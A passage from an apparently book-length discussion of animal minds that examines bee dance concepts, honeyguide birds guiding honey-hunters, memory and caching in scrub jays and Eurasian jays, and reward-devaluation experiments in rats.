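Philosophers often require more of a thinker than the ability to add two vectors. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to recombine its concepts freely. As *Invertebrate Minds* puts it, a creature with the concepts F, G, a and b must be able to form thoughts from every possible combination of them. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full can also think that the bath is hot and that the kettle is full. If she could think only the first two thoughts, we might doubt that she had separate concepts of kettles, baths, heat and fullness.

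In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2012) distinguishes several versions of the constraint. He argues that some have no good justification, and that the others support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Requiring that every concept combine with every other seems excessive, because people can make little sense of the thought that Tuesday is thirsty. A weaker version requires only that each concept can combine with a range of others. Bee dances seem to meet this requirement, since bees can signal any direction together with any of a wide range of distances. They dance for water, resin and new nest sites as well as food. A bee that can represent nectar 200 m to the north and water 400 m to the east can presumably represent water to the north and nectar to the east.

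Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that Carruthers has not shown that bees satisfy the constraint, or that we can attribute definite concepts to them. Carruthers also thinks that even the human mind consists largely of specialised parts, or modules. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues that a mind built this way could not recombine its concepts freely. If so, people as Carruthers describes them would not satisfy the constraint.

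The philosopher Elisabeth Camp treats conceptual thought more as a matter of degree. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), she considers how widely a creature can recombine its representations and how far it can use them without a prompt from its surroundings. A recruited bee can act on the location indicated by a dance after leaving the dancer, so she does not depend entirely on what is in front of her. But she needed a dance to prompt her to represent that location at all, and nothing suggests that she can later wonder whether there might be flowers elsewhere.

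This seems a better way to describe bees than a pass or fail. They recombine directions, distances and kinds of resource quite freely, but there is much less evidence that they connect these with other facts. Gould's lake experiment would have been such evidence if it had held up. To reject the dance for the right reason, a follower would have had to combine the locations of the food and the lake with something she knew about water.

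### Describing and directing at once

Ruth Millikan's concept of pushmi-pullyu representations offers a simpler account of how followers use dances. The waggle dance, one of her examples, both describes where the food is and directs other bees to go there. A bee may simply respond to a dance by flying to the food, whereas a person who hears that there is bread in the kitchen may get some, tell a friend or stay where she is, depending on what she wants.

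The recruits that Riley and colleagues carried away from the hive fit this account well, because they followed the course even though it no longer led to food. The behavior of the foragers that ignored dances is also compatible with it. A dance and a memory could each push a bee towards a different place, and the bee would follow the stronger push. Neither would have to work like a belief.

The recruits that turned back towards the real food are harder to explain if the dance directs them only to fly a certain course. Flying that course from where they were would not have led them to the food, but they could still use the fact about its location. Millikan could reply that the dance directs bees to a place, which they can reach by more than one route. On this view, the recruits carried out the instruction flexibly, but the fact and the instruction were still inseparable.

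Better evidence that followers can separate the two would come from dances for a place they had reason to avoid. Researchers could use a harmless trap to frighten bees at one of two feeders equally far from the hive, and then let them follow other bees' dances for each. They would have to watch the followers inside the hive to avoid the problem with Gould's experiment, and keep the scent of both feeders the same, since bees might otherwise react to a smell they had learned to fear. If followers stayed home only when the dance indicated the dangerous place, they would be combining a dancer's message with their own memory to reach the opposite decision from the one the dance normally produces.

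## Honeyguides that lead people to bees' nests

A dancing honeybee directs other bees, usually from her own colony, but the greater honeyguide, a small brown African bird, leads people to wild bees' nests. After they have taken the honey, it eats the wax they leave behind. Honeyguides grow up in the nests of other species, and nobody trains them to guide people. Their partnership with people therefore lets us try to separate what is innate from what the birds have to learn, and ask whether two animals can cooperate without understanding each other.

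### What the bird and the people do

Honeyguides can digest wax, which most vertebrates can't. *One good turn* (Spottiswoode, 2017) explains why they need help to get it. They are very good at finding bees' nests, but most nests are in holes high up in trees, and the bees can sting a honeyguide to death. People can deal with the bees but have much more trouble finding the nests.

A honeyguide approaches a person, makes a chattering call and then flies from tree to tree towards a nest. When the chatter fades, the followers search the branches and sometimes hit the trunks with their axes to bring the bees out. The Yao honey-hunters of northern Mozambique wrap dry wood in green leaves, light it and raise it to the nest on a forked pole. The smoke drives the bees out, and the hunters fell the tree and chop the nest open. Many of them then leave some wax for the bird on a bed of fresh leaves.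 The guide usually has to share this reward with other honeyguides.

Hussein Isack and Heinz-Ulrich Reyer published the first thorough study of guiding in 1989. The Boran people of northern Kenya said they could tell from the way the bird flew, perched and called how far away a nest was, in which direction it lay, and when they had reached it. Reed College's *Honeyguides* describes how the two researchers tested the claim about direction. Once they knew where a nest was, they left it unopened, went back to where they had started and let a bird guide them again. It took them along much the same route. When they started from other sides of the nest, birds led them by different routes that were still direct. If there were two nests in the area, the birds led them to the nearer one 88% of the time. The birds therefore seemed to know where the nests were and could set a course from wherever they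 met a person, rather than repeating a fixed flight.

The bird also changes its call near the nest. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025) reports that in 17 of the 20 recorded hunts that ended at bees, the bird switched from chattering to a distinct "indication" call, on average about 63 m from the nest. If the people finish there quickly, the bird may start chattering again and lead them to another nest.

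Honeyguides are fairly reliable guides. Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate* reports that in Mozambique, 73 of 97 hunts led by a bird found at least one nest. On 58 journeys to separate nests, the birds' initial course was off by an average of 1.7°, but errors to the left and right cancel out in that average. Judging from the uncertainty the researchers give, individual journeys probably varied by roughly 35°, so a follower has to keep watching the bird.

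### Why guiding seems to be innate

A female honeyguide lays her egg in the burrow or tree hole of another bird, such as a bee-eater or a hoopoe, and punctures the eggs already there. Her chick hatches blind, with sharp hooks on its beak, and kills any other chicks that hatch. The host birds feed it for about a month, until it leaves. It never knows its parents, and its hosts don't guide people, so it can't have learned to guide from either.

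A young honeyguide could still learn to guide from other honeyguides after leaving the nest. But Spottiswoode and Wood (2023), in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, give two further reasons to think guiding is innate. Young birds try to guide people within weeks of leaving the nest, and honeyguides try to guide people even where hardly anyone follows them.

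The second reason is stronger. Young honeyguides gather at harvests to scrounge wax, so even a bird a few weeks out of the nest may have seen others guide. But where people seldom follow, a young bird has little chance to see guiding succeed. Experience still matters, since birds become more or less inclined to guide depending on how people respond.

In the blog post *Honeyguides and humans* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), the biologist Jerry Coyne suggests a more direct test, which is to raise chicks by hand, release them and see whether they recognise the honey-hunters' call before they have met other honeyguides. This would resemble the experiment on young honeybees that had no older dancers to follow. It could also show whether the urge to guide and the recognition of a call develop separately.

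### A call that attracts the birds

Yao honey-hunters make a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm", only when they want a honeyguide or are following one. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the call affects the birds.

Spottiswoode and two honey-hunters walked silently through the bush for 15 minutes at a time while a loudspeaker played a sound every seven seconds, always at the same volume. It played the honey-hunting call in 24 trials, ordinary human sounds (the hunters' own names or the Yao words for "honey" and "honeyguide") in another 24, and the sound of a ring-necked dove in the other 24.

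| Sound played | A honeyguide guided them | They reached a bees' nest |
|---|---|---|
| Honey-hunting call | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Names and ordinary words | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Dove | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The birds evidently responded to the call itself and not just to signs of people nearby, since ordinary words attracted no more of them than the sound of a dove did. It is less clear whether the call also keeps a bird guiding once it has started. The percentages come from 13 nests in 16 guided trials with the call, and 8 in 14 with the other sounds. That difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance.

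### Local and foreign calls

The Hadza people of northern Tanzania use a melodic whistle instead. Spottiswoode and Wood played both peoples' calls in both countries, along with recordings of honey-hunters shouting their own names. They made 77 walks of up to 15 minutes in Mozambique and 75 of up to 30 minutes in Tanzania, where they expected fewer honeyguides. These are the shares of walks on which a bird began to guide them:

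| Sound played | Tanzania | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24.0% | 73.1% |
| Man shouting his name | 26.1% | 50.0% |

The researchers concluded that honeyguides learn the call of the people they live among. If the birds were innately attracted to both calls, both should have worked well in both countries. The researchers also tested whether each call carries better in its home landscape. They measured how much the recordings faded between 3 m and 30 m from the loudspeaker, and found that the landscape made no difference.

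Learning is a much more likely explanation for this pattern than genetic differences between the two populations. Honeyguides from different parts of Africa show no obvious differences in appearance or in the DNA that researchers have compared, which suggests that they interbreed too widely to have evolved a separate instinct for each local call. However, the experiment compared populations and did not follow any bird as it learned.

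The result is also less clear-cut in Mozambique than in Tanzania. In Mozambique the local call did much better than the foreign one, but when Spottiswoode and Wood compared the local call with shouted names, a difference as large as the one they found could arise by chance about one time in ten. They suggest that a human voice may itself be a promising sign to the birds in Mozambique, since most people in the area are likely to be interested in honey. In Tanzania a voice is a weaker sign, because the Hadza share their land with Datoga herders, who don't hunt for honey. If this explanation is right, the birds have learned something about voices in general as well as about one call, but the study wasn't designed to test it.

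A honeyguide that often finds wax after hearing a whistle may simply come to associate the two, so learning the call need not involve much insight.

### Dialects and young birds

Calls vary on a smaller scale too. Jessica van der Wal and colleagues recorded 131 honey-hunters in 13 villages in Mozambique's Niassa Special Reserve. The University of Cape Town's *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides* (2026) reports that the further apart two villages were, the more their calls differed, and that differences in habitat didn't explain this. Hunters who had moved to another village seemed to have adopted the calls used there.

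Spottiswoode thinks the birds are probably learning these dialects too, but the recordings show only how people call, not whether a honeyguide prefers the version from the nearest village. If it does, hunters would have a reason to call as their neighbours do, as Philipp Heeb, a researcher who was not involved in the study, points out in Live Science's *In the search for bees, Mozambique honey hunters and birds*.

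Nobody yet knows how a young honeyguide learns a honey-hunter's call. Van der Wal thinks it learns from other honeyguides as they interact with people. This would be quicker than each bird finding out for itself, because there are many honeyguides and few honey-hunters. But a young bird could learn around others without copying them. It might follow the noise to a harvest, hear the hunters calling and find wax there, which would be enough for it to associate the call with food.

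### Evolved signals and intended meanings

Biologists generally count something as a signal if it changes another creature's behaviour and evolved because it does so. A mosquito can find a sleeping man by the carbon dioxide he breathes out, but his breath is not a signal, because breathing out didn't evolve to attract mosquitoes. A flower's bright petals are a signal to bees, even though the flower doesn't intend to communicate.

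The honeyguide's chatter clearly meets this standard. It brings people to a nest that the bird can't open, and the bird gets wax as a result. Greater honeyguides are otherwise inconspicuous unless they are singing, so a noisy approach to a large animal needs an explanation like this. The chatter also seems to have evolved for people in particular. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* finds no conclusive evidence that honeyguides cooperate with any other species, despite stories that they lead honey badgers to nests.

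In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper add that the receiver's response must have evolved as well. The honeyguide fits this condition less well, because people learn from one another to follow it. But natural selection could favour guiding as long as people followed, however they came to do so.

The philosopher Paul Grice described a more demanding kind of communication in *Meaning* (1957). He argued that a speaker means something if she intends to affect her audience through their recognising that intention. Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with somebody else to drawing him a picture of it. The man would learn of this from the photograph even if he found it by accident, but he would learn of it from the drawing only if he realised that someone was trying to tell him something.

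To communicate in Grice's sense, a honeyguide would have to want its follower to recognise that it was trying to show him a nest. But it might only want him to come to the nest, and have learned or inherited a way of bringing him there, without any idea of what he thinks. Its behaviour would still be purposeful, and closer to acting for a reason than anything a flower does.

Some observations are consistent with such a purpose. One bird that Lloyd-Jones and colleagues followed stayed in sight 15 to 25 m ahead of them, chattering steadily while the hunters answered. But a bird could do the same by following two simple rules: call while a person is in view, and fly on when the person gets close.

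Observing how honeyguides respond when followers behave unexpectedly would provide better evidence. If a man walked confidently to the wrong tree, a bird that wanted him to reach the nest should go back and try again, perhaps in a different way. If a man was already opening the nest, the bird should stop trying to lead him there. A bird that called just as much in both cases would probably be responding only to the presence of people. Passing these tests would still not show that the bird cared whether anyone recognised its intention, and it is hard to think of an experiment on honeyguides that would.

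### Birds that lead people to snakes

Many African peoples say that a honeyguide sometimes leads a person to a dangerous animal, and some say that it does this to punish someone who left it no wax. If it does punish people for this, it must remember how a particular person treated it, which would be some evidence that it understands its partners.

Lloyd-Jones and colleagues found that honeyguides do lead people to animals other than bees, though rarely. Of the 108 hunts in 2018 that led somewhere definite, four ended at such animals, one each at a puff adder, a black mamba, a python and a dead galago (a small nocturnal primate). Each time, the bird fell silent there, as it does at a bees' nest, and both usable sound recordings include the indication call. The researchers therefore say that the birds led people to these animals deliberately, by which they mean that the people did not just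 pass them on the way to a nest.

They found no sign that it was punishment. Birds were not significantly more likely to lead people to these animals in places where hunters had recently left nests unharvested, although four cases are too few to show much. Punishment would also work only if a bird met the same hunter again and changed how he behaved. This is unlikely, because each hunter ranges over more than 800 km² and deals with many honeyguides.

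The researchers think a memory error is the best explanation. A honeyguide may remember where it saw a snake much as it remembers where it saw bees, and then pick the wrong place. They reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations. People can overlook a bees' nest, so there may have been one nearby, although a search within 20 m of the mamba found none. If the researchers are right, the bird represents where food is and can be wrong about it. That would help to explain how it leads people from new starting points, but we still wouldn't know whether it has any idea of what its followers believe.

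The partnership doesn't seem to require the bird to reason. An innate urge to lead people, a good memory for nests and a learned association between a call and wax would be enough to explain what researchers have seen so far.

### What the people work out

The people do reason about the bird. When Lloyd-Jones and colleagues asked 21 Yao honey-hunters why they leave wax, all said that it encourages honeyguides to lead them to bees in future and to warn them of dangerous animals. The Hadza draw the opposite conclusion. According to *Mutualism and Manipulation in Hadza-Honeyguide Interactions*, they hide, bury and burn honeycomb to keep the bird hungry so that it will guide them again.

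Both policies depend on a view of what the bird wants and how it will respond, and these views may not both be correct. Honeyguides keep guiding in places where people withhold wax, so the Yao may be wrong to think that an unrewarded bird will be less helpful. A hunter who shares his wax for that reason is still rational in the process sense if he has good grounds for his belief.

Hadza men also hunt game on their honey-gathering trips, and they told researchers that they whistle partly to "sound like birds". A human voice might attract a honeyguide but would also frighten their prey.

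Much of what honey-hunters do is tradition, and they learn their calls from their fathers or other elders. But they can also explain that they keep to these calls because anyone who called differently would find less honey. Spottiswoode and Wood checked this with figures from Tanzania, where Hadza hunters found 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide's help and 0.5 without it. The local whistle attracted a bird on about 81% of walks, so a hunter who whistles can expect 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 2.8 nests an hour. With the Yao call, which attracted one on 24% of walks, he could expect about 1.2.

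## Jays that store seeds and plant trees

Unlike a honey-hunter who leaves wax for a honeyguide, a jay that buries an acorn can't say what it hopes to gain. Burying the acorn may have several results, including a winter meal for the jay and a new oak tree. Natural selection can explain why jays bury food, but that explanation doesn't show which of these results, if any, a particular jay is trying to bring about. To find out, researchers have spoiled or removed the food jays stored, and let other jays watch while a jay stored food.

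### Who benefits from a buried acorn

Jays and nutcrackers, both in the crow family, hide nuts and insects in cracks and loose soil. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, report that these birds use thousands of hiding places, leave food there for hours to months, and have a 50% to 99% chance of recovering it. At those rates, a bird that buried 3,000 acorns would leave between 30 and 1,500 in the ground, perhaps because it forgot them, died or didn't need them. Mice eat some of these and others rot, but burial keeps acorns moist and hides them from other animals, so a few sprout.

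The oak also benefits when jays carry its acorns away, because an acorn directly under its parent gets little light and many animals search for acorns there. *Long-term woodland restoration on lowland farmland through passive rewilding* reports that wood mice typically carry acorns tens of metres, while jays may carry them hundreds of metres. One abandoned field in that study had 147 oak seedlings per hectare after two years, but only 6 of ash, whose seeds travel on the wind. Squirrels and mice also bury acorns, so jays probably didn't plant all of the oaks. Many young oaks in such fields later died.

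Jays bury acorns and come back to eat them, but the oak benefits from the ones they leave in the ground. In biology, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. The function of burying acorns is almost certainly to feed the jay, not to plant oaks. An oak takes decades to bear acorns, so the jay that planted it will probably be dead by then, and any other jay can eat them.

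Nutcrackers also store many seeds where they are unlikely to grow into trees. *Scatter-hoarding birds disperse seeds to sites unfavorable for plant regeneration* reports that tracked spotted nutcrackers carried the seeds of Swiss stone pines up to 8.5 km, taking most of them to low ground outside the pine's known range in the area. *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* compares four American species and reports that the two most dependent on stored pine seeds, Clark's nutcracker and the pinyon jay, had especially accurate spatial memories. This makes sense if selection favoured birds that found their seeds again, even though recovering them leaves fewer to grow.

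Natural selection also acts on oaks, and may favour acorns that jays like to carry. This can conflict with an oak's other needs. The kermes oak's small, bitter acorns are poorly suited to insect larvae, but *Overcoming Obstacles* reports that jays and other animals that disperse acorns like them least.

A jay need not want what improves its fitness. People evolved a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, but a child who takes a biscuit wants the biscuit, not energy. A jay might bury an acorn because it expects to eat it later, or simply because it has an urge to push nuts into the ground. Nothing suggests that it wants a tree, and Bossema even described European jays tugging at oak seedlings to get at the acorns still attached.

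### The urge to hide things

Much of the research on what jays want has used hand-raised western scrub jays, a North American species. They hide food without any training. *The prospective cognition of food caching and recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* (Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, 2006) reports that the birds even hide stones when they have no suitable food. A jay thinking only of its next meal would not hide stones, so the researchers conclude that the birds have an innate and somewhat compulsive urge to hide things. The urge varies with their present appetite. After eating powdered peanuts, which they couldn't hide, the jays hid fewer whole peanuts.

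But they can learn not to hide a particular food. In one experiment, jays hid peanuts and wax worms (moth larvae, their favourite food) in trays. Before returning the trays, the researchers replaced the worms with ones they had made taste unpleasant. After two rounds the jays hid fewer worms than peanuts, and after four they hid almost none, although they still preferred to eat fresh worms when given a choice.

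The jays got their trays back four hours later in some rounds and four days later in others. Rewards and punishments don't normally affect an animal's behaviour after such long delays, so the jays must have used memory to connect the bad worms with having hidden them. Clayton and colleagues suggest two ways this could work. A jay that digs up a bad worm might remember hiding it, which weakens its urge to hide worms in future. Or it might remember the bad worms the next time it has some to hide, and expect the new ones to go bad too. The jay would be looking ahead only in the second case, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

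### Worms, peanuts and time

Finding food again requires a different kind of memory. A rat can learn that one lever brings water and another brings food without remembering any particular event. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, tested whether jays also remember how long ago they hid something.

They first taught one group of jays that worms are fresh after 4 hours but rotten after 124. Each jay then hid worms and peanuts in opposite halves of a sand-filled tray, 120 hours apart. It got the tray back 4 hours after hiding the second food, when worms hidden second should still have been fresh but worms hidden first should have been rotten. For the final tests, the researchers removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the birds could not see or smell where anything had been.

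A second group had always found fresh worms, because the researchers secretly replaced the old ones. For a third group, the worms had always disappeared after the long delay, as if another bird had stolen them. These are the shares of birds that searched the worm side first:

| What the birds had learned about old worms | Worms hidden 4 hours ago | Worms hidden 124 hours ago |
|---|---|---|
| They rot | 80% | 0% |
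| They stay fresh | 100% | 100% |
| They disappear | 100% | 71% |

The second group shows that the first had not forgotten the worms after five days. However, the groups were small, and the 80% was four birds out of five.

The psychologist Endel Tulving used "episodic memory" to mean remembering a particular event from one's own past, which in people includes a feeling of reliving it. Clayton and Dickinson called the jays' memory "episodic-like" because researchers can't tell from a jay's behaviour whether it relives the event.

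A jay might pass this test without a sense of time, by avoiding any worms that it remembers only faintly. But *Why might animals remember?* describes a later experiment in which scrub jays learned the opposite rule, to look for worms after a long delay but not after a short one. So they don't just avoid whatever they remember least well, although they could still be judging a memory's age by how faint it is.

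Another experiment, described by Brea and colleagues, tested whether jays could apply new information to food they had already hidden. The birds had previously found crickets still fresh after three days. They then hid crickets and peanuts in a different tray on each of three days. On the fourth and fifth days, they got back the first two trays and found the crickets rotten. On the sixth day, they searched the third tray less for crickets than for peanuts. They had hidden those crickets before learning that crickets would rot so soon, so they must have combined an old memory with what they had learned since.

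Clayton and Dickinson also tested whether jays keep track of what they have already taken. Clayton and colleagues describe how the birds hid three peanuts and three pieces of dog food in each of two trays, then retrieved the peanuts from tray 1 and the dog food from tray 2. Jays that then ate their fill of dog food should have wanted the peanuts left in tray 2. An animal that only associated trays with foods should have preferred tray 1, where it had hidden or retrieved peanuts six times rather than three. The jays searched more in tray 2, and mostly in the half where the peanuts should still have been. The researchers had removed the remaining food, so the birds were relying on memory.

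Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, repeated the basic test with pine nuts instead of peanuts and with two extra trays that the birds had never used. Only four of their 11 birds completed it. After 4 hours, all four searched the worm tray first, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. After 76 hours, only one searched the pine-nut tray first, the number expected from guessing.

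Over the whole 20 minutes, the birds on average searched the worm tray most after the short delay and the pine-nut tray most after the long one, but most of the statistical tests were inconclusive. Worsfold and colleagues think the results strengthen the case for episodic-like memory. The short-delay results do, but the study adds little evidence that the birds switched to the nuts once the worms were old.

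### Thieves that move their own food

Jays watch one another hide food and come back later to steal it. In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let scrub jays hide food in a tray, either alone or in front of another jay, and gave them the tray back in private three hours later. Jays that had stolen from others often moved their food to new places if another bird had watched them hide it, but seldom if they had hidden it alone. Jays that had never stolen hardly moved any food in either case.

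Clayton and colleagues suggest that the experienced thieves used their own past to predict what the other bird would do. They rule out an innate habit, because the inexperienced birds would then have moved their food too. They also rule out reward, because the birds never got a chance to recover the food they had moved. The first argument is weaker than the second, because an innate disposition can need a particular experience to bring it out, and stealing might be that experience for jays.

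Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, proposed a simpler explanation. They made a computer model of a jay that hides and moves more food whenever it is under stress, without any reasoning about thieves. Being near another bird is stressful, especially a dominant one, so the model jay keeps moving its food while the other bird watches. It then makes more mistakes about where the food is. When it later looks in the wrong place and finds nothing, the added stress makes it move food again.

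In *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, Thom and Clayton (2013) tested whether stress explains why jays move food they have hidden. Eight scrub jays each hid peanut halves in the same tray twice, once in front of another jay and once alone, and the researchers marked the nuts to tell the two sets apart. Later, in private, the birds took out a larger share of the nuts they had hidden in front of the other jay than of those they had hidden alone. General stress doesn't easily explain this, because it should have made them move neighbouring nuts too.

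In a second experiment, the researchers removed all the peanuts a jay had hidden, about 14 on average, and then gave it 40 more. The jays hid no more of these than they did after searching a tray where they had never had food to hide. Under the model, missing food upsets jays, and these birds had lost everything they had hidden. However, Thom and Clayton did not measure stress directly, so the theft may not have upset the birds. The experiment also had too few birds to rule out a small effect, and the researchers didn't count how often the jays moved food while first hiding it.

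These results count against the stress model, but they don't show that jays imagine what a thief knows. A jay could remember which nuts it hid while another bird was present, and have a learned or inherited tendency to move them.

### Eurasian jays that did not hide from rivals

Researchers have also reported that Eurasian jays, the species Bossema studied burying acorns, protect their food. Legg and Clayton (2014), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, gave them one tray behind a clear screen and another behind an opaque one. The jays hid a larger share of their food behind the opaque screen when another jay was nearby. In another study, they preferred to hide the food that the other jay had just eaten its fill of and was therefore less likely to steal.

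In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) tested whether jays could take account of both what a rival sees and what it wants. They found no sign of this in their first two experiments, so they tried to repeat the earlier results and failed. When they repeated Legg and Clayton's experiment in full, the typical jay hid 50% of its food behind the opaque screen with a rival present and 44% without one. That difference could easily be due to chance.

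Amodio and colleagues worked in the same laboratory, with many of the same birds. They had usable results from only about seven jays in each experiment, so they could have missed a modest effect. The birds were also about five years older, and since no jay was allowed to rob them during these experiments, they may have learned that they didn't need to hide food from a rival. But the earlier experiments were small too. If researchers run many small experiments and publish mainly the successful ones, the published effects will tend to be larger than the real ones.

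The failure doesn't refute the work on scrub jays, which are a different species and did a different task. But Clayton took part in both the original experiments and the attempts to repeat them, so results from an independent group would be valuable. Such results would be difficult to get for Eurasian jays, because Amodio and colleagues knew of no other laboratory that kept them.

### A room without breakfast

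According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for the sake of a need they don't feel yet. Caroline Raby and colleagues tested this in 2007 with eight scrub jays. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes cages with three rooms in a row. The jays had no food overnight and spent two hours each morning shut in one of the end rooms, where they always got breakfast in one and never in the other. After three mornings in each, the jays got whole pine nuts one evening and could hide them in either end room. They hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast.

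The jays might have associated that room with hunger, so in a second experiment they got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog food in the other. In the evening, they tended to hide each food in the room where they usually got the other. They had only one chance to hide food in each experiment, so they couldn't have been repeating something that had worked before.

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) discusses Sara Shettleworth's alternative proposal that jays may just tend to hide each food in places where they have not found much of it. This would spread out their stores, so a thief that found one store of a food would not get all of it. Wild American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts up to 2 km from the tree before burying them. A jay with this tendency will provide itself with breakfast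 without thinking about the next morning.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave Eurasian jays access to three rooms in turn over nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. For a bird that started with peanuts in room A, the pattern was:

| Room | Food on the three visits | Food due next time | A planner should hide | A bird that spreads food out should hide |
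|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |
| B | Macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts |
| C | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |

One of the six birds tested hid its food as a planner should, and another hid nothing. Overall, the results fitted neither explanation, because what each bird hid depended on which food it preferred, not on the room. In a second experiment the choice was simpler, between food and no food, but the jays still spread their stores evenly over the rooms. This is poor evidence against planning, because many people would need written notes to keep track of a three-day cycle and a two-day cycle at once, but it doesn't support Shettleworth's explanation either.

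Brea and colleagues built a computer model of a jay that cannot imagine the future, and ran it through 28 published experiments. The model jay gets hungry and remembers what it hid, where and how long ago. If it is hungry in a place, it becomes more inclined to hide food there, which is enough to make it stock the room where it gets no breakfast. If it finds rotten food, it becomes less inclined to hide that kind of food, or to look for it after it has been stored that long.

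With as many simulated birds as real ones, the model reproduced the main statistical results only about half the time. With ten times as many, it reproduced 85% to 90% of them. A version that planned ahead did no better. However, the researchers had to adjust the model separately for each experiment because no single set of values worked well for all of them, and this flexibility makes a good match less impressive. The model shows that jays don't need to plan to produce these results, but it doesn't rule out that they can plan.

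### Innate aims and learned means

Jays combine instinct and reason when they store and recover food. They have an innate urge to hide food, strong enough that they will bury stones, but they use memories of particular events to decide which food to dig up. People combine the two in much the same way. A man's hunger is innate, yet he may leave the fish in the fridge because he remembers buying it five days ago and knows that fish goes off.

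Calling the jays' behaviour associative also doesn't settle whether it is rational. Brea and colleagues' model learns by strengthening and weakening connections, but to do this it must store the kind, place and age of each piece of food. Its associations are much more elaborate than those of a chicken that pecks when a light flashes.

The cricket experiment is probably the best evidence that jays reason in the broad sense of combining information to reach a new decision. The birds remembered hiding crickets three days earlier, had since learned that crickets rot in three days, and looked for peanuts instead. In the model, finding the first rotten crickets weakens a connection that applies to all crickets of that age, including those in the third tray. The jays changed their search when their evidence changed, which is what responding to reasons without reflection requires. Some philosophers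 would still deny that this is reasoning, because the jays never consider whether their evidence is good.

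## Rats that act on what they know, and rats that act from habit

Jays have an innate urge to hide food, so it is hard to tell how much of their hiding depends on what they expect to gain from it. Rats, however, have to learn to press levers for food, and researchers can control what they learn. Experiments on rats are therefore a good way to test the idea that an animal can have reasons for what it has learned to do, but not for what it does by instinct.

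### Spoiling the reward

In 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the response the animal has just made. On this view, a rat presses a lever because it sees the lever, and the food matters only because it strengthened that connection in the past. But the rat may instead press because it has learned that pressing brings food, and it wants the food. An ordinary hungry rat would press in either case.

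The devaluation test distinguishes between the two explanations. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, with no lever present, it eats the same food and researchers inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. They repeat this until the rat refuses the food. The researchers then return the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should now press less, but if the sight of the lever simply triggers the response, it should press as much as before, since it never felt sick after pressing.

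The researchers withhold the food at the end because a rat that got it again could learn from the first mouthful that pressing has a bad result. Without the food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now unpleasant.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave every rat two foods, one it earned by pressing a lever and one that came whatever it did. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others in the final test. Both groups had felt sick, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference.

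The rats' pressing was therefore goal-directed action, which depends on what the animal has learned the action will produce and on how much it now wants that result. We could write the rat's reasons as a short argument: pressing brings this food, I don't want this food, so I won't press. The experiment shows that both pieces of information affected what the rat did, but not that anything like these sentences went through its mind.

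### Finding out that sugar is nasty

While on holiday in Sicily, Dickinson got the idea for a later experiment. He tried watermelon from a market for the first time and enjoyed it. That evening he made himself ill on red wine. A couple of days later he went back for more watermelon, and discovered only when he tasted it that it now disgusted him.

Bernard Balleine and Dickinson (1991) did something similar to rats. Savanah, in *Can Rats Reason?*, describes how they trained rats in a single session to press a lever for sugar solution. They made half of the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, which was too late to give them an aversion to the sugar. Next, some of the rats in each group drank sugar solution again, and the others drank water. In the final test, pressing brought nothing:

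| When the rats fell ill | What they drank next | Lever presses | Visits to the food tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Sugar solution | 62 | 61 |
| Immediately | Water | 130 | 53 |
| Six hours later | Sugar solution | 120 | 110 |
| Six hours later | Water | 132 | 148 |

The rats that had fallen ill immediately but had not tasted sugar since then pressed about as often as the rats with no aversion. Like Dickinson on his way back to the market, they seem not to have known that they would no longer like what they were after. After tasting the sugar again, they pressed about half as much.

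But both groups that had fallen ill immediately made fewer visits to the tray, whether or not they had tasted the sugar again. Savanah suggests that a chain of associations from the tray to the sugar to the sickness could explain this, but accepts that it doesn't explain the lever pressing. So the same rat may press a lever because of what it knows and avoid the tray a moment later because of a simpler association.

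Savanah still doubts that the rats reasoned, partly because a rat that had worked out that pressing brings something nasty should have stopped altogether. This seems too strict, because these rats had first learned to press for water and so had another possible reason to try the lever. Savanah also suggests that rats perceive what a lever offers them, which the psychologist James Gibson called an affordance, without having any concept of it. That may be right, but a rat that presses less because it no longer wants what the lever offers is still acting on what it has learned about the consequences.

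### How practice makes a habit

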